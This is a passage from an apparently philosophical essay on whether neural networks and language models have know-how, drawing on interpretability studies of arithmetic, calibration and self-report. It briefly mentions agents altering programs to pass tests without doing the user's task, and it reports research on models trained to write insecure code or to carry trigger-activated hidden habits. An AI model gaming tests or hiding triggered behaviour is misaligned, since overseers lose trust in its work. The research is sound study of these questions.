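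Piccinini and Hetherington reject intellectualism in *Knowing That as Knowing How*, but they too think this argument against it is weak. There is considerable evidence that the brain systems for the two kinds of memory overlap. And even if procedural memory were entirely separate, it might consist of stored instructions that nobody can consciously recall. H.M.'s case shows that a skill can improve without conscious knowledge of how it improved, but not what form the improved state takes.

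People with normal memories also misdescribe what they do. Ball players move their eyes ahead of the ball when catching it, but believe they watch it the whole time. An intellectualist can say that a player has a true belief about her method as well as this false one. On Stalnaker's dispositional account of belief, her habit of using the method successfully is enough for her to have the true belief. But if dispositions to act are enough for belief, Ryle's opponents have come much closer to his view. Stalnaker suggests that intellectualism about know-how is best understood as a form of anti-intellectualism about knowledge and belief.

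### Could knowing a fact be a kind of knowing how?

Piccinini and Hetherington turn intellectualism around. In their view, knowing that $P$ is knowing how to do four things and exercising that know-how:

- represent that $P$,
- ground the representation in the fact that $P$,
- use the representation to guide action when needed, and
- store traces of such representations.

Suppose you know that your dog is in front of you. You know how to represent him as being there, how to base this representation on his actually being there (perhaps by looking), and how to use it to avoid tripping over him. If he is in the garden instead, you still have these abilities, but you can't base the representation on his being in front of you, so you don't know that he is. This is why Piccinini and Hetherington require you to exercise the know-how as well as have it. When you aren't thinking about a fact, a stored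 trace can be enough for you to know it. They say the trace might be a pattern of connection weights that produces the representation under suitable conditions, much like what researchers think they have found for the Eiffel Tower.

Piccinini and Hetherington point out that intellectualists and opponents who treat knowing a fact as a kind of knowing how can each translate the other's claims into their own terms. If Ana knows how to add, an intellectualist infers that she knows that some method $w$ is a way to add. The opponents' analysis then implies that she knows how to represent accurately that $w$ is a way to add. The intellectualist infers that she knows that some other method $w'$ is a way to represent this, and the two sides can continue indefinitely. To decide between them, Piccinini and Hetherington look at how the system works.

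They use a test from Jerry Fodor. If a system acts by executing stored instructions, it knows that those are the operations to perform. If it acts without instructions, because someone built it that way or it wired itself that way, it simply knows how to do what it does. They argue that brains are systems of the second kind. Neuroscientists have found no central processor that reads coded instructions from a separate memory, and neural circuits acquire new abilities by changing themselves in response to feedback. Training likewise changes the weights a network computes with, so by this test an artificial network that learned to add would know how to add.

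A pocket calculator's circuits would pass Fodor's test too. Piccinini and Hetherington deny that digital processors really know arithmetic, because designers and users give the processors' states their meaning. In their view, learning selects a brain's operations and gives its states content at the same time. On this view, a network would need content of its own to know how to do something, so the dispute over whether training can provide that content bears on know-how as well as representation.

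A defender of tacit knowledge in Davies's sense can also object to the test. If a shared cause inside the network matches a rule for addition, the network may know that rule tacitly, even though it stores no instructions. The word "ground" raises a further difficulty, because grounding a representation in a fact is close to what other philosophers call justification, and Piccinini and Hetherington say they don't aim to explain how it works. They also set aside knowledge that doesn't come from experience, which probably includes knowing that 47 and 38 make 85. So their account gives us a reason to say that an adding network knows how to add, but it doesn't readily explain what it would be for the network to know the sums.

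### Control and intention

Both sides of the debate agree that someone who does something intentionally knows how to do it. Many, including Hawley and Kieran Setiya, go further and say that knowing how to do something is being able to do it intentionally. This explains why Susie doesn't know how to annoy Joe, since she smokes on purpose but the smoke doesn't annoy him. Boylan rejects this equivalence because of the reading on which Rachmaninov still knows how to play his concerto.

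Intellectualists have a new argument based on the link between know-how and intentional action. On many theories, doing something intentionally requires a plan, which includes beliefs about which means will lead to the person's end. If those beliefs have to be knowledge, then know-how always comes with knowledge of facts. This requirement would explain why someone who defuses a bomb by cutting a wire at random doesn't defuse it intentionally. Setiya objects that a man whose hand was once paralysed might clench his fist intentionally without believing beforehand that he can. Pavese replies that the man must at least think he has some chance of success, and that this estimate may itself be a kind of knowledge. That seems weak grounds for saying that he knows a way to clench his fist.

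On Pavese's account, skill requires more than know-how. She describes skills as abilities that people actively learn and that typically show in controlled actions. Control includes adjusting an action while it is under way, as a painter does when a line goes wrong, and choosing whether to use the skill at all. A good chess player who wants to lose can see the best move and make a different one, and she is still a good player. Someone who always manages to calm crying babies but has no idea how she does it has a knack rather than a skill.

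Pavese argues that people can control what they do only if they know what they are doing, which requires them to know in advance how to do it. She also argues that people improve their skills by noticing mistakes, testing better methods and taking advice, and that a state they can revise in this way must involve knowledge of facts. This last step is the most doubtful, because gradient descent also corrects errors, whether or not the network knows anything. Pavese could answer that gradient descent doesn't revise the network for reasons. She says that repetition and reinforcement are enough to acquire a habit but not a skill, and by that standard much of a network's training looks like habit formation.

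Ellen Fridland agrees that control is essential to skill but denies that knowledge of facts can fully explain it. On her account, skilled people also rely on attention and fine adjustments of movement, and only the strategic part of control needs such knowledge. Hubert Dreyfus went further, arguing that experts absorbed in a game of tennis don't represent their goals. These accounts fit bodily skills best. Adding two large numbers involves keeping track of intermediate results, so even someone who agreed with Dreyfus about tennis might expect a system that adds to represent something.

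How trained networks actually add is a question for experiments, but the views disagree about what those experiments would have to find:

| View | What a network would need in order to know how to add two numbers |
|---|---|
| Know-how as simple ability | It reliably gives the right sum. |
| Ryle | Training gave it the ability and could improve it, and the ability shows in several ways, such as spotting other people's wrong sums. |
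| Stanley and Williamson | It knows, of some method, that this is a way for it to add, and it thinks of the method practically. |
| Pavese on practical representation | It has the same knowledge, and represents the method as a combination of operations that it can carry out, such as adding digits and carrying. |
| Boylan | It knows how it is able to add or, on the weaker reading, how it could have been able to. |
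| Hawley and Setiya | It can add intentionally, so it must be capable of having intentions. |
| Pavese on skill | It learned to add through active practice, can correct itself partway or give a wrong sum on purpose, and has lasting knowledge of how to add that it can revise for reasons. |
| Piccinini and Hetherington | Learning has shaped it to add without stored instructions, and its states have content that it acquired for itself. |

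## Do networks know how to do the tasks they perform?

Addition is a good test case because researchers have worked out almost completely how one small network does it. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, so numbers wrap around after 112 as the hours do on a clock. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is 13 more than 113, so the answer is 13.

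The network's input was two numbers and an equals sign. Each number was a separate token, and nothing in the input indicated that 56 comes after 55. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums. It eventually answered nearly all the others correctly, so it can't just have memorised the sums in its training data.

### Adding by going round a circle

The network turns each number $a$ into $\cos(2\pi ka/p)$ and $\sin(2\pi ka/p)$, where $p$ is the modulus and the frequency $k$ is the number of times the cosine and sine waves repeat between 0 and $p$. These two values are the coordinates of a point on a circle, so adding numbers corresponds to combining rotations.

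Take 5 + 4 with $p = 7$ and $k = 1$. The number 5 is five sevenths of the way round the circle, at $(-0.223, -0.975)$, and 4 is at $(-0.901, -0.434)$. The network combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y, \qquad \sin(x+y) = \sin x\cos y + \cos x\sin y.$$

The first identity gives $0.200 - 0.423 = -0.223$ and the second gives $0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975$. The point $(-0.223, 0.975)$ is the position of the number 2. Nine steps around a circle of seven points end in the same place as two, so the network doesn't need a separate step to find the remainder.

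The network's last weights then score every possible answer $c$ by

$$\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p},$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 when $a + b - c$ is a multiple of $p$. For 5 + 4, the answer 2 wins:

| Answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score 1 and the answers next to it 0.998, which is almost the same. The network avoids this by adding up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2. In the small example, adding the scores for $k = 2$ and $k = 3$ brings the right answer's total to 3 and every wrong answer's total to −0.5.

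Nanda and colleagues have unusually good evidence that the network works like this. They found ten directions in the MLP activations, two for each frequency, that closely matched the predicted waves. When they removed these directions, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from treating all 113 answers as equally likely. When they kept only these directions, the loss halved. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 MLP units with values from simple formulas in sines and cosines, without changing accuracy.

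*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating network also used these trigonometric identities when pictures represented the numbers. But modular addition doesn't require them. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) mentions earlier work in which networks without attention learned the task by other methods.

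### From memorising to a method

The network took time to learn this method. It soon answered every training sum correctly but still failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late, sudden improvement grokking.

To see what was happening before the jump, Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did at each stage with only the five key frequencies, and then without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training sums and did not use these frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it gradually built the circular method, although its performance on new sums hardly changed. Between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, it lost what it had memorised, and its accuracy on new sums rose sharply.

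The training penalised large weights, which seems to be why the network switched. The circular method needs smaller weights than memorising does, so once the network had learned this method, the penalty favoured dropping the memorised sums. Without this penalty or something similar, the networks never learned to generalise. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) similarly describes a competition between circuits that memorise and circuits that generalise.

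The middle stage is awkward for the view that knowing how to do something is being able to do it. The network already had most of a correct method, but *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that noise from the memorised sums badly interfered with it. The network was a little like the pianist with the damaged finger, who still has a method but can't carry it out. On the ability view, the network learned how to add at about the 10,000th pass. An intellectualist who thought the network knew anything at all could say that it learned earlier.

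### What the small network has learned

The finished network meets the simplest standard for knowing how, since it reliably gives the right answer. It is also a very good example of tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, because the same ten directions contribute to every sum, and removing them ruins the network's answers in general. This is much better evidence of a shared internal cause than we have for a language model's answers about the Eiffel Tower's location. If the network tacitly knows a rule, though, it is a rule for combining waves rather than the one children learn at school.

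The method also resembles the programs in Pavese's account of practical representation, because it breaks the task into operations the network can carry out. But it is hard to say that the network represents *numbers*. If we double every number modulo 7, the sum 5 + 4 = 2 becomes 3 + 1 = 4, which is also true, and every other true sum stays true. So even a complete table of sums does not determine which token means 1 and which means 2. The network's tokens could equally stand for the positions of a wheel with 113 teeth. Piccinini and Hetherington require a system's states to have content of their own, and this network's states seem to have at most the content they share with the wheel.

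Ryle would have a different objection, that this network can do only one task. Its input has room for two numbers and its output is always an answer. A person who knows how to add can usually also spot a mistake in someone else's sum, add three numbers and work out what to add to 4 to get 9. Someone could build a larger network around this one that did these things, but then the larger network would be the better candidate for knowing how to add.

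### How language models add

Language models can do arithmetic, which they learn along with everything else in their training text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found parallel paths. One estimates the sum as somewhere near 92, and another uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they lead to 95. The features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 were also active in texts with no written sum, such as a list of references where the model had to supply the year of a journal article.

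When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. That method is correct, but the model had used a different one. Its mistake doesn't show that it can't add, just as ball players can catch even though they misdescribe how they do it. The model may know that carrying is a way to add, and may be able to add that way when it writes out the steps, but use another method when it answers immediately.

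In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four other language models, mainly Llama 3 8B. They gave the models prompts such as "226 − 68 =", which had to be answered in a single token, and examined the individual MLP units that most affected the answer. One unit responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and makes answers in that range more likely. Other units respond when, for example, the first number is even. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics", many rough rules that each make the right answer slightly more likely, rather than a general algorithm or a memorised list of sums.

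They could match 91% of the most important units to a rule of this kind. Switching off all the units for one rule reduced accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points on sums the rule applied to, and by less on other sums. The models still got many of the affected sums right, partly because other rules also supported the answer. In the Pythia model, switching off 25 relevant units in each layer brought accuracy close to zero.

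Nikankin and colleagues also used the copies of Pythia to look for a change of method like the small network's, but didn't find one. The heuristics appeared gradually and explained most of the model's success from the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic. So we can't assume that a language model will eventually replace its heuristics with an exact method, as the small network replaced its memorised sums.

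### Are heuristics a method?

Rough rules can combine into a fairly systematic method. For 226 − 68, if one rule limits the answer to numbers from 150 to 159 and another requires the last digit to be 8, only 158 satisfies both. Claude's parallel paths combine in a similar way. Even the small network's method depends on combining weak evidence, since each of its waves gives some wrong answers high scores. But its waves fit every possible sum, whereas the rules in Llama 3 don't cover every case.

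Nikankin and colleagues looked for the cause of those gaps. On average, more units applied to the sums the model got wrong than to the ones it got right, though they had suspected that too few rules might be the cause. In total, the units gave the right answer slightly less support on the sums the model got wrong. Some units also failed to respond to sums that fitted their rule. We would expect this if training strengthened each rule because it often helps, without guaranteeing that the rules together always give the right answer.

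The researchers acknowledge that they chose the categories of rule themselves, so another scheme might reveal more order. They also studied models that treat a number such as 226 as one token, which makes it harder to use a method that works digit by digit. They tested only immediate answers, whereas a model that writes out its working can deal with one column at a time and use the earlier digits in its own text. An agent can also write and run a short program, which gives exact answers to sums far too long for its heuristics.

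None of the main theories of know-how requires a person to use a single elegant method. Most adults use rough rules for mental arithmetic, such as rounding 59 up to 60 and then taking 1 away. For an ability theorist, know-how depends on how often the rules succeed and on which sums. An intellectualist can treat the whole collection of rules as the model's way of adding, but must then explain what it is for the model to know that this is a way to add. That knowledge seems harder to find inside the network than the rules themselves.

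### Understanding a principle

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use the small network to argue that machines can have a kind of understanding, which they divide into three levels. A model has conceptual understanding when it connects different descriptions of the same thing, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge" and "the orange bridge in San Francisco". It has state-of-the-world understanding when it connects these concepts into facts, or keeps track of a changing situation, as Othello-GPT does. It has principled understanding when it stops relying on many separate facts and uses a principle that unifies them. They think the small network reached this highest level when it replaced its memorised sums with the circular method.

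They also describe a simpler general procedure, called an induction head, which completes repeated patterns. If "Michael Jordan" appears early in a text, the network can use it to predict "Jordan" after a later "Michael". One attention head marks "Jordan" as the token that followed "Michael". When "Michael" appears again, another head finds the marked token and copies it. The procedure works equally well for "Marie Curie" or a random string of tokens, so it isn't a stored association between particular names. Beckmann and Queloz don't count it as principled understanding, because it doesn't connect facts by a principle. But it shows that a network can learn a procedure that works on content that wasn't in its training data.

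Their standard for principled understanding requires generalising to new cases and compressing many facts into one rule. The small network clearly does both. But philosophers who write about explanatory understanding usually require a person to grasp why something is so. A student who understands modular addition can explain why the numbers wrap around, and could probably adapt her method to a different modulus. The small network can do neither. It uses a principle, which may be enough for knowing how to add, but it is less clear that it understands the principle.

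Conclusions about this network may also not apply to language models. Nikankin and colleagues' results suggest that the models they studied do not use a single unifying principle for ordinary arithmetic, at least when they answer immediately. Beckmann and Queloz accept that machine understanding differs greatly from ours, and mention that language models run several mechanisms in parallel. They conclude that we should stop asking whether these models understand, yes or no, and develop concepts that fit how they work. But parallel mechanisms alone may not make the models so different from us, since people also estimate a sum and check its last digit, perhaps without noticing that they are doing both.

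### Learning procedures from text

Language models may learn general procedures from the worked examples that people write. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Laura Ruis and colleagues looked for evidence of this. They estimated how much each document in a 2.5-billion-token sample of the pretraining text had influenced particular answers from two models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. Some questions required recalling facts, and others required simple mathematical reasoning, such as finding the slope of a line through two points.

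The models drew on mostly different documents for each factual question, and the most influential ones often contained the answer. For reasoning questions, the answer was usually missing from the most influential documents. A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with other slope questions with different numbers, and many of these documents showed how to solve such problems with a formula or code.

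This is good evidence that the models don't only look up solutions to these problems. Knowing facts and knowing how also seem to depend on different kinds of training text. However, the influence scores only estimate what would happen if a document's weight in training changed slightly, and the sample was a small part of the pretraining text, so it could have missed an important document. The reasoning problems were also easy.

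Many of the influential documents state facts about how to do something, so an intellectualist might count the result as support. But a learner can acquire a skill from instructions without storing them. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (Conway-Smith, 2026) builds on a theory in which people start by slowly following explicit rules, and practice turns the rules into automatic routines. A language model in pretraining never follows the rules in this way. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to predict the worked example, which may produce a routine, a memory of the rule, or both.

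### Stating a rule and following it

If language models can store a rule without learning the routine, they should sometimes state the rule correctly but fail to follow it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time but often could not use them. In one example, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, filled in a missing word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme.

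Mancoridis and colleagues scored these failures on a scale where 0 means no mistakes and 1 means doing no better than chance. After a correct definition, the models scored 0.55 for classifying examples and 0.40 for both producing and editing them. The classification questions had two options, so a score of 0.55 means that the models were wrong a little over a quarter of the time, not 55% of the time. That is still a high error rate for someone who can define the concept. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

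The study is more convincing as a warning about tests. When a student gives a good definition, we take it as evidence that she can use the concept, because few people learn to define concepts they can't apply. Ryle's chess pupil, who recites every maxim and plays stupidly, is unusual among people, but such cases may be common among language models, which were trained on an enormous number of definitions.

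*Scaffolding the Strategist* (Singh, 2026) reports a more extreme gap. Singh gave two of OpenAI's smaller models problems about rival cafés that compete on location and price. In some problems, the model had to infer hidden information, such as a competitor's costs, from the prices and sales. GPT-5.2 judged whether each answer identified the right principle and whether it applied the principle correctly. GPT-4.1-mini identified the right principle in 29.6% of its answers but applied it correctly in none. GPT-5-mini, which reasons before answering, identified the principle in 37.0% and applied it correctly in 18.5%.

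These percentages come from only 27 answers per model, to three questions that Singh asked in three wordings, three times each. GPT-4.1-mini named the principle in eight of its 27 answers, so most of its failures were not cases of knowing a principle and being unable to use it. It earned an average of 5.76 points out of 10 on these problems, which suggests that the standard for carrying out the principle was strict. A person checked a quarter of the judge's scores and nearly always agreed with them, but Singh does not report a separate check of the judgements about whether a model named the principle and carried it out.

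Singh also asked the models to state the relevant principles, then make predictions, then decide. This time GPT-5-mini named the right principle in seven answers and carried it out in seven, and Singh concludes that the gap had closed. But his table still lists a gap in four answers. The figures are consistent if the model did both in three answers, only named the principle in four and only carried it out in four. In that case the gap ran in both directions, and in the last four answers the model would be closer to the pianist who can't say what her fingers do.

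Some of these results have a simpler explanation than that language models know facts but lack know-how. To infer a competitor's costs, a model needs the right principle, the right equations and several correct calculations, and a mistake in any of these would spoil the answer. An algebra mistake doesn't show that an economics student can only recite economics. GPT-4o's rhyme is harder to explain this way, because choosing a rhyming word takes little besides knowing what a rhyme is.

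### Long tasks and mistakes

Longer tasks are a better test of whether a model can use its knowledge. As of 2026, coding agents can complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person hours. An agent may have to read thousands of lines of code and change several files, which it could not do just by reciting principles of good programming.

Success at such tasks is also evidence that agents correct their mistakes. Suppose a task has 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If any mistake ruins the result, the agent succeeds only about 37% of the time. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, only one step in a thousand stays wrong, and it succeeds about 90% of the time. An agent that regularly finishes long tasks must therefore make extremely few mistakes or be good at repairing them.

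This sort of repair fits Ryle's idea of intelligent performance much better than the small network's sums do. The agent can show the same ability in different ways, by writing a function, finding a bug in someone else's or explaining why a test failed. The repair also comes closer to meeting Pavese's requirement that skilled people adjust what they are doing as they go. However, the agent's success is partly due to its surroundings, because it learns from failed tests that something is wrong and might not notice without them. An agent can also change a program so that it passes the tests without doing what the user wanted, which would show that it can pass tests but not that it can write the program.

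*Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024) argues more generally that trained networks know how to do things in Ryle's sense. We check whether someone knows how to play the piano by asking her to play, and the paper holds that we can judge networks the same way, by having them translate or play Go. It denies that networks usually have "knowledge with a rationale", which places a result within a wider theory that explains it. For example, people knew from experience that the sun rises every day, but only an astronomical theory explained this and showed why it isn't true near the poles.

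The paper bases this denial on the claim that people can't understand what happens inside most networks. That reason is weaker than it looks. We now understand very well why the small network's answers are right, but our explanation gives the network no more of a rationale than it had before. Conversely, a language model can write a proof that mathematicians can check, even if nobody knows how the model found it. Whether a system has a rationale seems to depend on what it can offer in support of its answer, and our understanding its weights is neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

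### Intention and control

A sceptic can accept all these abilities and still deny that they are skills. Stuart, in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, follows Pavese in treating skills as abilities that people learn, practise and have some control over. Seeing is a mere ability because most people do nothing to acquire it, whereas spotting a tumour in an X-ray is a skill because a radiologist works to acquire it and directs her attention as she looks. Stuart thinks that current AI systems have impressive abilities but no skills, and he compares their abilities with a slime mould's ability to find efficient paths to food.

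He argues roughly as follows:

1. Skills show themselves in intentional actions over which the agent has some control.
2. Intentional actions come from purposes, reasons or desires, which are states with content about the world.
3. An AI algorithm is a set of rules for manipulating symbols that have no connection with real things.
4. So it has no such states, does not act intentionally and has no skills.

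The third step is the weakest. It describes the program that runs a network, but a trained network also has states that track things and guide its output, and when it is trained on the results of actions, some of those states are plausibly about the world. Stuart grants that this is controversial. He doesn't argue that AI systems can't be responsible for what they do, but relies on this being the majority view among philosophers of AI. He also says abilities can be programmed and skills can't. But nobody programs a network to spot tumours. It learns from examples, as a radiologist partly does, though unlike the radiologist it doesn't learn by trying to improve.

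Control is easier to test than responsibility. Conway-Smith defines cognitive control as regulating processes such as attention, memory and reasoning to reach goals in the outside world. The small network has none, since it does the same computation for every sum and can't decide to give a wrong answer. A language model can give a wrong sum when a user asks for one, and an agent can abandon a plan that isn't working. We take behaviours like these as signs of control in people. A sceptic may reply that the model only produces a different output for a different input. The sceptic then needs to explain what more a person does when they miss a shot on purpose because a friend asked them to.

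Even if Stuart is right about skill, networks may still have know-how, because he separates the two. On his view, someone who has taken a few swimming lessons may know how to swim without being a skilled swimmer. His argument would extend to know-how only if knowing how to do something also required being able to do it intentionally, as Hawley and Setiya think. The case for attributing intentions is strongest for agents that pursue a goal through many changes of plan, and it is very weak for a network that can only add numbers.

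### Does skill need a body?

Hubert Dreyfus, one of the best-known critics of early AI, argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that human skill does not consist in following rules. A beginner at chess or driving may need rules, but an expert sees what the situation calls for and responds. Dreyfus therefore thought that programs built from explicit rules would never match human experts. *Deep Learning and Knowledge* recounts that when engineers built such programs in the 1970s, the experts they interviewed often couldn't state any rules for what they did.

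Trained networks avoid this objection, since nobody has to write down the rules. In some ways they resemble Dreyfus's expert more than his opponents' programs. But another of his objections does apply to networks. He thought that people find situations similar because they have human bodies, needs and interests, and that a network without these would generalise from its training in ways that people wouldn't. Image networks do make some strange mistakes. *Deep Learning and Knowledge* mentions a network that correctly classified a photograph of an elephant, then classified it as a car after a change to a few pixels that no person would notice.

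Such mistakes show that a network's ability can be fragile where a person's is not, but they don't rule out know-how, since people also have odd weaknesses, such as optical illusions. The lack of a body matters more for some tasks than for others. A language model can explain the front crawl in detail, but it has never kept its balance in water or timed a breath. At best it is like the ski instructor who can teach but can't ski. In arithmetic and programming, by contrast, the numbers and the code are in the text that the model reads and writes, so it can practise the tasks themselves.

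## Can a network tell what it knows?

Claude 3.5 Haiku could add 36 and 59, yet it gave a mistaken account of how it did so. *The Cognizer's Innards* (Clark and Karmiloff-Smith, 1993) draws a distinction that fits this case. Knowledge is *in* a system if it shapes what the system does. It is also knowledge *for* the system if other parts can use it for other purposes, such as planning, correcting mistakes or answering questions about it.

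Annette Karmiloff-Smith, a developmental psychologist, had watched children make this change. When she asked them to draw a man who doesn't exist, children of about five mostly changed the size or shape of a part or left one off. Children of about nine also interrupted their usual drawing routine to add parts from elsewhere, such as wings. She thought the younger children could only run the routine from start to finish, and that they later redescribed it to themselves as a set of parts they could rearrange, even though it already worked.

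The networks of the time seemed to learn a routine and go no further. NETtalk, a 1987 network, learned to turn English spelling into speech sounds. When researchers analysed its hidden units, they found that it treated vowels and consonants differently. But NETtalk could use this difference only to pronounce words, and it would have needed retraining to sort letters into vowels and consonants. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith thought that nothing in such networks led them to redescribe what they had learned. They wanted a model of a mind that "enriches itself from within by re-representing the knowledge that it has already represented", a phrase Dennett (1993) quotes with approval in *Learning & Labeling*.

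A language model is a less clear-cut case. Its training text includes poems, dictionaries and spelling lessons, so what it learns about vowels for one purpose may also help with another. It might then acquire flexible knowledge without a separate stage of redescription. But some of its knowledge still seems to be only in the network, such as the correct answers that Gekhman and colleagues' probe could find but the model never gave.

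### Grades of explicitness

Knowledge can also be available to different degrees. In *A Theory of Implicit and Explicit Knowledge* (1999), the psychologists Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner divide a thought such as "I know that this is a cat" into parts and ask which parts a system represents explicitly. For example, if the word "butter" flashes on a screen too briefly for a viewer to notice, she may still recognise "bread" faster afterwards. Something in her registers *butter*, but she doesn't represent the fact that the word on the screen was "butter".

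Applied to a language model and the Eiffel Tower, their main grades are roughly these:

1. The model represents a property, such as being in Paris.
2. It represents the tower as having that property.
3. It represents this as a fact, unlike the tower's move to Berlin in a story.
4. It represents itself as knowing the fact, and not just guessing.

Each grade requires the ones before it. Marks and Tegmark's truth direction may be evidence of the third grade. A network that can tell what it knows would have to reach the fourth.

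Dienes and his colleagues had a way to test whether people can tell what they know. Volunteers memorise strings of letters that follow hidden rules, then judge whether new strings follow them too. They often do better than chance even when they say they are guessing. If they are no more accurate when they feel sure, they have some knowledge of the rules but can't tell when they are using it. Researchers can likewise compare a network's confidence with its accuracy.

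### Confidence and accuracy

A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. To measure how far a model falls short of this, researchers sort its answers into groups by confidence and compute the expected calibration error,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\big|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 right, and gives another 50 with 60% confidence and gets 25 right. Its confidence is exactly right for the first 50 and 10 points too high for the rest, so its error is 0.05.

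In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with up to 52 billion weights. The larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The researchers also had models answer open questions and then estimate the probability that each answer was true. The estimates were better when a model was first shown several of its other attempts at the same question.

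They then trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. For each training question, they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The predictions partly carried over to new kinds of question but were less well calibrated there. The predicted probability of a correct answer also rose when the prompt included a document containing the answer.

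This last experiment is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems, because the models learned from a record of their own successes. Like a probe, it shows that the models contained information about their chances of answering correctly, but not that they were already using it. The experiment in which models judged their own proposed answers is more convincing because it relies on their ordinary ability to answer questions.

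Good calibration doesn't show that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, either. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. Researchers therefore also check how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one.

Later results are mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that calibration error on part of a multiple-choice exam rose from 0.007 in the base model to 0.074 after post-training. More recent models still answer many questions that they should decline. In AA-Omniscience, a 2025 test of 6,000 factual questions by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was right a little over half the time. In about 88% of the other cases, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The model may still have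 had information about its chances of being right. Training may have rewarded it for guessing anyway, just as a student may guess in an exam while knowing that she is guessing.

### Familiar names

To find out whether a model uses such information, researchers have looked for the internal states that lead it to answer or decline. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Javier Ferrando and colleagues studied Google's Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders. They counted a sports player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They found some directions that were active mainly at known names and others that were active mainly at unknown ones.

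Adding an "unknown" direction made the chat version of the model refuse almost every question, including questions about names it knew. Adding a "known" direction made it more likely to invent facts about people who don't exist. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had not been trained to refuse questions. In post-training, the network therefore seems to have learned a new use for a distinction it could already make. This is close to what Clark and Karmiloff-Smith thought NETtalk couldn't do, although the network needed further training to do it.

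Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found a similar mechanism. Features for declining to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model outputs that Michael Jordan plays basketball but declines to name a sport for Michael Batkin, a person the researchers made up. When the researchers intervened on these features, the model output that Batkin plays chess.

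The mechanism can also fail without any intervention. When the model was asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper he didn't write. His name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model couldn't recall one of his papers. People make a similar mistake. Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter reported in 1992 that people who had often seen the numbers in an arithmetic problem tended to feel they knew its answer, even if they had never seen those numbers combined that way.

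These features may therefore represent how familiar a name is rather than whether the model knows the answer. The two usually go together, so we again face Fodor's disjunction problem. To separate them, researchers would need names that appear often in the training text with very little information about them, and rare names about which the model has learned a lot.

### Habits that nobody described

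A model can also have information about its own behaviour. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on choices between options such as a certain $50 and a 10% chance of $500. The riskier option was the answer in every example, but the examples never used words such as "risk". When the researchers asked the model to describe its attitude in one word, it tended to give answers like "bold" or "reckless". Models trained to make cautious choices described themselves as cautious. Other models, trained to write insecure code without saying so, tended to report that their code was insecure.

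These reports were roughly accurate even in their details. Random differences between training runs made some models take more risks than others, and the models that took more risks tended to rate themselves as riskier. But models that had learned a habit that appeared only when the prompt contained a particular trigger could only sometimes report having such a habit, and normally couldn't identify the trigger.

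One explanation doesn't require the model to examine itself. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang et al., 2025) found that training of this sort often has much the same effect as adding one fixed vector to the activations. If the vector represents something like risk-taking, it will make the model both choose gambles and call itself bold. The self-description would then be accurate because it has the same cause as the habit, not because the model has detected the habit. Similarly, a person who becomes more confident may take more risks and describe herself in bolder words without noticing the change.

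### Planted concepts

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey tried to test more directly whether models can detect their own states. He recorded a model's activations just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words to get a vector $v$ for the concept. He then told the model that he might plant a thought in its activations, added the vector in some trials ($h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$), and asked whether it noticed anything.

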